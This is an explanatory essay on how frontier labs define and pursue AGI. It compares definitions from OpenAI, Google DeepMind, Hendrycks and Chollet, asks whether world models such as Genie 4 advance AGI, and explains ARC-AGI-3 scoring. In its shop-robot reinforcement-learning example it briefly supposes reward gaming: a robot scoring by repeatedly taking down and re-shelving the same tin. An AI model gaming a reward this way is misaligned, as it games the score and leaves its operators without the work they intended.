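# AGI as the Goal of Frontier Labs, and Whether World Models Are Steps Toward It

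## The labs, their goal and the basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that roughly matches humans in breadth and level of ability. Several of the largest AI developers say they are working towards it. One of them, Google's AI research laboratory Google DeepMind, announced a system called Genie 4 on 27 October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Genie 4 turns a written description into a moving scene that a person or a program can act in. On its *Genie 4* page, the company called the ability to explore an unlimited range of realistic environments "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI".

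Genie 4 is a world model, which predicts how an environment changes, given its present state and an action. If a user steers left on a generated ski slope, the model predicts and draws the view a moment later. Google DeepMind justifies the AGI claim by saying that developers could train and test other AI systems in such scenes, so the claim does not require Genie 4 itself to be near AGI. The claim is still imprecise. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* complained that companies can report progress towards AGI without explaining how much they have made or what evidence would prove they had reached it. That seems a fair criticism of one sentence on a product page. Whether the sentence is true depends first on what the labs are aiming for.

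### What the labs say they are building

A frontier lab is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is the most explicit about AGI. On its *About* page, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That is a higher bar than human level, and the labs' definitions differ in other ways too.

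OpenAI's wording has changed over time. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that the company removed all the safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit business. The *About* page still describes the company as building "safe and beneficial AGI", a line below the mission. In *OpenAI just changed its principals*, Euronews (2026) found that the company's new principles emphasise AGI less than the 2018 version did. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, set out the new principles in *Our principles*, where he kept the mission sentence and wrote of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible.

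Six weeks later, OpenAI listed three current goals in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026): an automated AI researcher, faster economic growth with widely shared gains, and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. On this evidence, OpenAI has not dropped AGI as a goal. It now talks about AGI more as a product to hand out and less as a research target.

Google DeepMind gives AGI a less prominent place when describing itself. Its mission in *Finding humour in AI*, to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", does not mention AGI. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind writes that AI, "and ultimately" AGI, could drive one of the greatest transformations in history, and that DeepMind started in 2010 with the aim of building general AI systems.

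Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, avoids the term "AGI". Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document about the character and conduct the company wants its models to have, describes the mission as getting the world safely through the transition to transformative AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that AGI is an imprecise term loaded with science-fiction baggage and hype, and that he prefers "powerful AI". By that he means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to do anything a person working at a computer can do, and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026.

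Other companies aim directly for *superintelligence*, which usually means AI more intelligent than the smartest humans. Das (2025), in *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*, reported that Meta had put Alexandr Wang in charge of its Superintelligence Labs and that Microsoft had formed a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. OpenAI also uses the term, and on 30 November 2026 Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far such systems may surpass people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future.

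The labels overlap a good deal. Many people would call Amodei's powerful AI superintelligence, because it would outperform the most capable humans at computer work. The labs differ more visibly over what the system must do and how they expect to build it. None of OpenAI's three goals mentions simulated worlds, and the first is a bet on AI speeding up AI research. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, though it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Google DeepMind ties its claim about Genie 4 to agents that work in the physical world, where practice is harder to get.

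### The vocabulary, in a shop

Suppose a supermarket wants a wheeled robot with one arm to restock its shelves overnight.

The *agent* is the AI system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, in this case full shelves by morning. Its *environment* is whatever it acts on and observes, including the shelves, the crates, the floor and the night cleaner. The robot's own arm is also part of the environment, because the software only sends commands to the motors and needs the sensors to detect what the arm did. The *state* is the condition of the environment at one instant, down to the position of every tin and the puddle in aisle six. The agent never observes the whole state. A camera pointed at a shelf shows only the front row of tins, so the agent has to infer the rest from partial observations. An *action* is one command, which might be as fine as moving the gripper two centimetres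 left or as coarse as fetching the next crate.

The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action, and it is usually a neural network. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A world model instead outputs P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. The shop robot's policy might produce the command "open the gripper", and a world model of the shop would predict what then happens to the tin.

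A *reward* is a number that scores what happened. The developer might give +1 for each tin in its proper place and −5 for each one on the floor. *Reinforcement learning* is the method of improving a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. The agent tries the task with some randomness in its choices, the training program records the rewards, and then it adjusts the network so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. This repeats, often millions of times. The total usually discounts later rewards:

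G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and γ is a number a little below 1. With γ = 0.9, a tin that reaches its place on the third action adds 0.81 to the total instead of 1, so the total is higher if the robot places the tin sooner.

An early success of the method at DeepMind was DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. Games suit reinforcement learning because they already have a score. In the shop, somebody has to invent one, and it is easy to get wrong. If the robot earns +1 every time it puts a tin on the shelf, the highest-scoring policy may be to take the same tin down and put it back over and over. Scoring the state of the shelves at closing time would prevent this, but the agent would get much less information about which of its thousands of movements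 helped.

A *language model* is a model that developers train first to predict text, and now usually images and other data as well. It can break an instruction such as "restock aisle four, and leave out anything dented" into steps for the part of the system that moves a robot's arm. Google DeepMind has tried a version of this in simulation. In its example, the language model Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a robot's task, and Genie 4 receives the steps as captions while it renders the scene.

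A language model needs other software around it to drive a robot. This software, called the *harness*, supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. In the shop, the harness would pass camera images to the model, keep a list of finished aisles, turn "pick up the tin" into a call to the arm's controller and limit the number of retries after a failure.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. For example, the tasks might be to fill a hundred half-empty shelves, with ten minutes for each, and the score might be the number the robot fills correctly. The same model can score higher if its harness gives it a better memory or three retries instead of one, so a benchmark result measures the model and the harness together.

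### Hand-written and learned simulators

A simulator takes a state and an action and returns the next state, so the agent can practise on it as it would in the real environment.

In a hand-written simulator, a programmer codes the rules. For the shop, the programmer enters the mass and radius of a tin, the friction between the tin and the shelf, the strength of gravity and a procedure for detecting when two objects touch. The program then calculates the tin's path in very small time steps. Anyone can read the rules, and the developer can change one number and run the same test again. The drawback is the labour, because someone has to write code before a yoghurt carton can leak, and a new branch with different shelving needs new modelling.

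Developers make a learned simulator by training a neural network on recordings of events. The network predicts what comes next, and training adjusts it when its predictions differ from the recording. With enough training, it can generate scenes that no one filmed. Developers don't enter physical properties such as the friction of a shelf by hand. They also don't program all of the simulator's behaviour, and some of it may surprise them. For example, Genie 3, the predecessor of Genie 4, keeps its scenes physically consistent by drawing on what it has already generated, an ability the researchers did not explicitly program, according to a TechCrunch report in Human Progress' *DeepMind thinks its new model presents a stepping stone toward AGI*.

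A learned simulator can therefore produce a new shop from a sentence of text. But when a tin behaves oddly, there is no line of code to check. Google DeepMind says that visual details and the permanence of objects can drift in Genie 4, more noticeably as a simulation runs longer. A robot in training might turn back to a shelf it had just filled with tins and find jars. The model also supports only a few minutes of continuous interaction.

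Neither kind of simulator comes with a goal, so the reward has to come from somewhere else. *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* (Jackson, 2025) notes that Genie 3 has no information about what the agent is trying to do and only simulates the results of its actions. Adding a reward to a hand-written simulator is fairly easy, because the program already holds the coordinates of every tin and can compare them with a plan of the shelf. If the simulator outputs only pictures, a person or another model has to judge from them whether the shelf is full, and that judge can also be wrong.

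### Why developers want simulation

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. If the shop robot needed 100,000 attempts at filling a shelf, and each took two minutes, one robot would need about 139 days of continuous work. Someone would also have to empty the shelf after every attempt. The number of attempts is invented but plausible. A thousand simulated copies running in parallel at real-time speed would finish in three hours and twenty minutes.

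Amodei makes the same point about AI in general. The first limit he lists on even very intelligent systems is the speed of the outside world. Agents have to act in the world to learn, and cells, animals, hardware and people can respond only so fast. A simulator avoids this delay only where someone already has the rules, or has recordings good enough to infer them from. That may be true of tins on a shelf, but it is much less true of an untested drug, because the experiment is meant to discover how the body responds.

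Training a robot in the physical world can also cause breakage and injury. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so a metal arm under its control will smash jars and may hit the cleaner. Eastern Eye's *Google unveils ‘Genie 3’ world model to train AI robots* describes the alternative, in which a robot practises in a virtual warehouse, handling objects and avoiding collisions with human-like figures, before it enters a physical one.

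Simulation also lets developers choose what situations the agent faces. A child running out from behind a display might appear only once in a year of real nights, and would be too dangerous to stage with a half-trained robot, but a simulator can repeat the event every few minutes. Observer's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 3, a Real-Time Virtual World Model* (2025) gives the example of a user adding a herd of deer to a ski slope by typing a prompt, to see how an agent copes. Simulation can also vary the setting, which matters because a robot that has practised in only one shop may have learned little beyond that shop's layout. Google DeepMind (2025) used this argument in its earlier case for world models, writing that they make it possible to train agents in "an unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments.

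All of these savings depend on the simulator accurately representing whatever matters to the task. TechRadar granted that Google has serious reasons to pursue world models, but warned that an AI that learns from inaccurate physics may get very good at solving problems that exist only in the simulation. Roboticists call the resulting loss of performance in the real world the sim-to-real gap. For example, if simulated tins never roll, a robot has no reason to learn to set them down gently, and the tins it places on a sloping shelf in a real shop will roll onto the floor.

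## What counts as AGI

Whether a world model brings AI closer to AGI depends partly on the definition of AGI. If an AGI has to be able to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, practice in generated worlds might help a lot. If it only has to earn money or pass written tests, the case for world models is weaker. Both kinds of definition are in use, and people who announce that AGI has arrived often don't say which one they mean. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman specified a definition or a test when they made such statements in September 2026.

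The term AGI is older than any of the frontier labs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in almost any phase of an operation. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 as a title for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. In that book, it meant systems that solve varied problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems that were unknown when the systems were built.

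In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that later writers weakened this idea by equating AGI with benchmark scores or economically useful work. Their account seems right about Goertzel's book but is less convincing as a history of the term, since Gubrud was already writing about replacing human intelligence in practical operations.

### OpenAI's charter and the Microsoft contract

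In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To meet this definition, AI would have to do more than half of economically valuable work better than people, with little supervision. What counts as more than half depends on whether one measures work by occupations, hours or wages.

It also depends on physical work, which the wording does not exclude. Suppose work is measured by wages, and jobs that can be done entirely at a computer earn 55% of the total. A system with no body that outperformed everyone at those jobs would be AGI. If the share were 45%, the system would also have to do some physical work, such as driving, cooking or laying pipes.

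For several years, a lot of money depended on this definition. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have lapsed once OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, and its definition repeats the charter's almost word for word, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

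As Willison recounts, The Information reported in December 2024 that under a later agreement, made in 2023, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

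Profit is a poor measure of general intelligence. A very good but narrow product could earn $100 billion, and a system equal to any human could earn little if a competitor gave away a similar one. The profit condition was also open to dispute as a contract term, because someone would have had to judge in advance whether the systems could generate the profits.

In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI it made. In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly stated that their contract's definition of AGI had not changed. They revised the agreement again in April. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft holds a non-exclusive licence until 2032, and OpenAI's revenue payments run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress".

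Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and Brockman has since said much the same. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese account of a September press briefing, reports that a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term was no longer connected to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a concept for the company's mission and spirit.

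### Human cognition as the standard

Google DeepMind's leaders define AGI by human cognitive abilities rather than by the jobs people do. Demis Hassabis, the lab's co-founder and chair, says he has always defined AGI as a system that can "exhibit all the cognitive abilities humans can" (The News, *New AGI benchmark*). The DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays that Hassabis directs with Legg and James Manyika of Google, uses nearly the same definition. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute's launch essay also notes that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, and that Legg thinks it is too early to declare that AGI has arrived.

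"All" makes this a demanding definition. A system that matched people at everything except remembering last week's work would not qualify.

Hassabis has also proposed what he calls the Einstein Test, in which developers would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Free Press Journal, 2026). Passing would be extraordinary, but the test fits his definition of AGI poorly, because almost every human would fail it and a system could pass it without being able to learn to drive. The test would also be hard to run, because any later text left in the training data might reveal the answer.

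The Einstein Test is a test of what Legg calls "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as composing symphonies or developing new scientific theories. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he distinguishes this from "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform.

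*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaces a single threshold for AGI with ratings of performance and generality. An "emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. A system is general if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, and otherwise narrow. The chess program Stockfish, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The paper rates the 2023 version of ChatGPT as emerging AGI and suggests that competent AGI is closest to what most people had meant by the term.

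Part of the disagreement over whether AGI exists is about where on this grid to put the label. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models. They were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Someone who requires competent performance can accept that description and still say that those models were not AGI.

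Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, propose a more detailed measure of the distance to AGI. They divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements or computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

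Evaluators would give the system a variety of tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks private to prevent the answers from leaking into its training data, and an outside party would audit the results. A large sample of people, representative of adults with at least an upper secondary education (roughly a high-school diploma), would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile showing the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty, for example 95% in reasoning and 20% in learning.

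The framework sets no official pass mark. It describes a system above the median in all ten faculties as able to match at least half the sample, but this standard is stricter than that description suggests. If the faculties were statistically independent, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but still well below half. An AI could therefore fall short of this standard and still have a profile no worse than a typical person's.

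Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can apply the whole framework yet. They also recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools, and accept the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness. They compare this to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

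### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental skills. It scores AI systems on ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing which kinds of test scores rise and fall together across people.

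| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep acquiring new information from experience and retain it. The models are now old, so their scores are more useful for showing how the method works than for judging current AI.

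"A Definition of AGI" deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch because its test is meant to measure the mind, not sensors or limbs. Spatial ability counts in a few areas, such as navigation memory and visual reasoning, but it makes up only a small part of the total, so a system could be very bad at finding its way around a building and still score above 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, so the weights aren't evidence that speed matters as much as reasoning.

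Adding up the points gives the same result as taking an arithmetic mean, and this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system scores 90% in nine abilities and zero in the tenth:

Arithmetic mean = (9 × 90 + 0) / 10 = 81

Geometric mean = (90⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

The geometric mean multiplies the scores before taking the root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero. If the missing ability is long-term memory, that seems too harsh, because a system that can do nothing at all also scores zero. But 81% seems too generous for a worker who starts each morning with no memory of the job.

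Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. It uses the generalised mean, a formula that includes both of these averages as special cases:

AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, n is the number of abilities and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the result is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, and lower values bring it closer to the weakest score. For the invented system above, the result is 81 at p = 1, about 73 at p = 0.5, about 59 at p = 0.25 and zero at p = 0. Fourati's final measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which is roughly a third of the maximum score for this system.

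On this measure, GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati starts from 58%, one point above the published total.) The measure's strictness is partly justified because human abilities depend on each other. For example, a poor working memory makes it hard to reason through a long problem.

Some of the numbers are fragile. GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati lists it as 16 because the calculation replaces every zero with 10⁻⁶ to keep the formula from breaking down. With ten abilities, a floor a thousand times higher would roughly double the 16. Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic than 58% because it is closer to GPT-5's results of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence because percentages on the two tests have no common scale.

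The choice of average doesn't change what counts as AGI under the definition, since a system with full marks in every ability scores 100% on any of them. It does affect how progress is measured, and therefore how much credit a world model would deserve. If a system were strong at everything except dealing with physical space, fixing that weakness would add a few points to an arithmetic mean and many more to a stricter average. Which average reflects the improvement more accurately depends on how many tasks the weakness blocks and whether the system can work around it, as a forgetful person does by keeping notes.

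### Learning in unfamiliar environments

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differed from that experience. He thinks skill itself is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can make a system excellent at a task by giving it enough examples or hand-written rules, even if it is poor at learning. If one system masters a new card game after 20 hands and another needs 20 million, both may end up playing equally well, but Chollet would call the first far more intelligent.

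Chollet's benchmarks are meant to capture this with puzzles that test-takers can't have practised. In the early versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 solved 24% of a private set that people find easy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since done well on an interactive successor, though. Chollet's definition gives a scale but doesn't specify the point on it that counts as AGI. In practice, he has suggested that AGI will be here when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

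Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence for any agent at all, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They describe it in words as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and in symbols as:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, which Legg and Hutter identify with its policy.
- μ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. This is also what a world model tries to learn.
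- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could reproduce, with rewards scaled so that the total in any one of them cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces the environment, so it measures how complex the environment is.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
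- Υ is the agent's overall score.

If there were only two environments, with programs 3 and 5 bits long (unrealistically short), their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one would score about 0.116, while an agent that earned 0.5 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one would score about 0.094. Simple environments dominate the total, which many people would find odd in a measure of intelligence.

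The formula has no built-in threshold for AGI either. Nobody can calculate a typical human's score to use as the bar, because the list of environments is infinite and mathematicians have proved that no program can compute K in every case. The weights also change with the programming language used to measure length. The formula is still useful for making "general" precise. The agent doesn't know in advance which environment it is in, so it has to learn as it goes to do well across all of them. Physical environments, such as a kitchen, get no special treatment.

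Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the "general" in AGI is nonsense. He argues that human intelligence is highly specialised and looks general to us only because we can't conceive of most of the problems we are unable to solve. In a public exchange with Hassabis in December 2025, he supported this with a calculation. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort the possible signals into "yes" and "no", and a brain with about 10¹⁴ connections can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of them.

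Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He said a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun then said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, since he objects to calling human-level ability "general".

LeCun's calculation does little to weaken the definitions above, because nearly all of those ways of sorting signals have no pattern, so no learner could do better than guess. But he makes a good case that the human level is not a natural endpoint. Goertzel, whose book introduced the term AGI to many researchers, agrees and told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

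### Space, bodies and learning on the job

World models could matter to AGI because they might help agents understand space, practise physical actions or learn in new situations. The table shows which definitions of AGI require each of these abilities. Few of the definitions mention all three, so several entries are inferences from the wording.

| Definition | Spatial understanding | Physical action | Learning on the job |
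|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Depends on which work counts towards "most" | Depends on which work counts towards "most" | Not mentioned, though many jobs need it |
| Microsoft–OpenAI profit threshold | No | No | No |
| *Levels of AGI* | Only for some non-physical tasks | No | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes, as part of perception | In part: movement is one kind of output | Yes |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for a small part of the score | No | Yes, under long-term memory storage |
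| Chollet | Only for tasks that need it | No | Yes, this is the core of the definition |
| Legg and Hutter | Only in environments that reward it | No, although the agent must act | Yes |
| Hassabis's full range of cognition | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Hassabis's Einstein Test | No | No | No |

No definition in the table clearly requires a body. The charter comes closest, but it would require one only if physical jobs make up enough of the economy. So the definitions alone, including Google DeepMind's, make it hard to support the claim that AGI needs world models because it must be able to control robots.

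The case for learning is stronger, since six of the nine rows require it. World models might help by giving an agent thousands of unfamiliar places to practise in, but an agent normally does this practice before it starts work. To learn on the job, it must also keep changing, or at least retain new information, after training ends, and a simulator alone doesn't provide that ability.

### Who decides whether a system qualifies

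The same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Aguilera Briones took the claim that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several kinds of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under *Levels of AGI*, the ten-ability approach and Chollet's definition. Under the economic definitions, it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the results need independent checking, but the pattern fits the wording of the definitions.

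The paper mainly proposes a procedure for governments and other institutions that have to decide whether to adopt someone else's definition of AGI. The procedure grades each definition on five criteria for how fit it is to settle public disputes, and aims to expose hidden assumptions in its wording. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" doesn't specify which humans, which tasks, or how much help or effort each side may use. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise the definition.

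The old Microsoft contract shows why such an audit is useful. The two companies with money at stake agreed on the definition between themselves and introduced outside verification only in October 2025, six months before making it irrelevant. A court might have been able to apply the $100 billion threshold, but it still would not have been a sensible standard for a regulator.

虎嗅网 argues that the continuing disagreement is itself evidence that AGI has not arrived, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would have settled it. This assumes that everyone is estimating the same quantity, but Chollet is measuring how efficiently a system learns, and OpenAI's charter is about how much work it can do. Aguilera Briones expects the dispute to continue however much new evidence there is about what AI can do, because people disagree about which achievements should count. That seems more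 likely, at least until a system meets all the definitions.

### Whether AGI is a good research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a 2025 position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, argues that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of consensus, because people who want different things appear to be working on one project. It also argues that such a vague goal encourages bad science, since researchers can't say what result would count against their ideas. Its third objection is that choices about which abilities matter involve values, though developers often present them as purely technical.

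"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" also questions how AGI became the goal. It describes a "goal lottery", in which funding, incentives and luck can make a goal dominant whether or not it deserves to be. It also warns of "generality debt", where developers rely on the promise of a general system to put off decisions they should be making now. For example, a company that expects AGI to restock its shelves one day may never work out how hard a robot should grip a jar, or who is responsible when it breaks one. The paper objects that the pursuit of AGI excludes many communities and disciplines from deciding what AI is for. It calls for researchers to state specific goals, pursue many different ones and include more people in choosing them.

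The best reply is that aiming for generality has worked. Language models trained to predict text turned out to be able to translate, write code and answer questions, which researchers had treated as separate problems. If the field had funded only narrow, well-specified projects, it might have taken much longer to discover this. A vague goal can also guide useful work. "Curing cancer" covers hundreds of diseases, and researchers make progress by turning it into questions they can test. Burnell et al. and Hendrycks et al. are trying to do the same for AGI.

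This reply answers the charge of bad science better than it answers the rest. Choosing ten abilities, weighting them equally and leaving out physical abilities are value judgements, even if the tests are careful. The success of language models is also a mixed example, because predicting the next word is a very specific training objective. AGI seems defensible as a long-term direction if researchers attach testable claims to it. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind could name the ability that practice in generated worlds should improve and the test that would measure the improvement.

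## Agents as evidence of AGI

The labs increasingly point to agents as evidence of progress because most definitions of AGI describe something closer to an agent than to a chatbot. A chatbot can do well on a written test by answering one question at a time, while an agent has to keep track of what its actions did and recover from its mistakes, sometimes for hours.

Hassabis did so in May 2026, when he called the next year of agents "a little bit like a practice run". According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he meant that governments and businesses would find out how unprepared they are before much more powerful systems arrive. He treated agents as evidence about timing, because seeing them work had made him more confident that the industry was on the right technical path, but he was not saying that they are already a kind of AGI. In Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google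 AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he added that an AGI will have to understand the physical world, and an agent that only operates a computer doesn't show that understanding.

OpenAI changed Fidji Simo's title from chief executive of applications to chief executive of "AGI deployment", as The Star's *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026) reported when she gave up the role in July. The new title shows how the company wants people to see its products, but it doesn't prove anything about the products themselves. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that OpenAI had dropped video generation to concentrate on AI that uses a computer for people, and he said of text models that "it is going to go to AGI". If he is right, AGI can be reached without generated worlds.

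### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can operate a computer, on 3 September 2026. Brockman ended the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a claim about history, since Brockman suggested that people might one day look back on Astra as the beginning of something. No test result from 2026 could disprove this claim. AGI Society quotes a more direct statement from Brockman's interview with the newsletter Stratechery: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

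Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reported that he promised 400,000 more Nvidia chips in the same post, and that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution that day. Huang had already announced AGI once that year, based on the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot (2026), which thought he sounded like he was trying to sell chips both times. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

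Huang gains if customers believe that more chips produce AGI. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, although it doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI's president announced the era of AGI, but shortly before the launch its chief executive, Altman, had called AGI an extremely vague term and come close to dismissing it as an irrelevant marketing term, according to 吴's Chinese essay *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (2026).

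The launch did come with test results, and the most striking was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 is the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed its 135 small video games to be unlike existing games and each other. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nothing moves until the player acts.

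The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) divides the work of figuring out and playing a game into exploring, modelling how the game behaves, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out the moves. In an invented example, a game opens with a grey square, some red blocks and a yellow outline in a corner. The player presses a key, and the grey square slides until it hits a block. Another key turns the blocks. After a few moves, the player may guess that the outline is a target because it has the same shape as the square, and then work out which turns and slides would get the square there. The next level might add a second square that moves in the opposite direction.

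Reaching the end isn't enough for a high score, because the player also has to get there in few actions:

Score for a level = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent needs 20, it scores 25%. The foundation stops an agent at five times the baseline, so a completed level is worth at least 4%, and a cap limits the extra credit for beating the baseline. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, an agent that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. Squaring increases the penalty for trying moves at random. Slow or expensive thinking doesn't lower the score, since only actions count.

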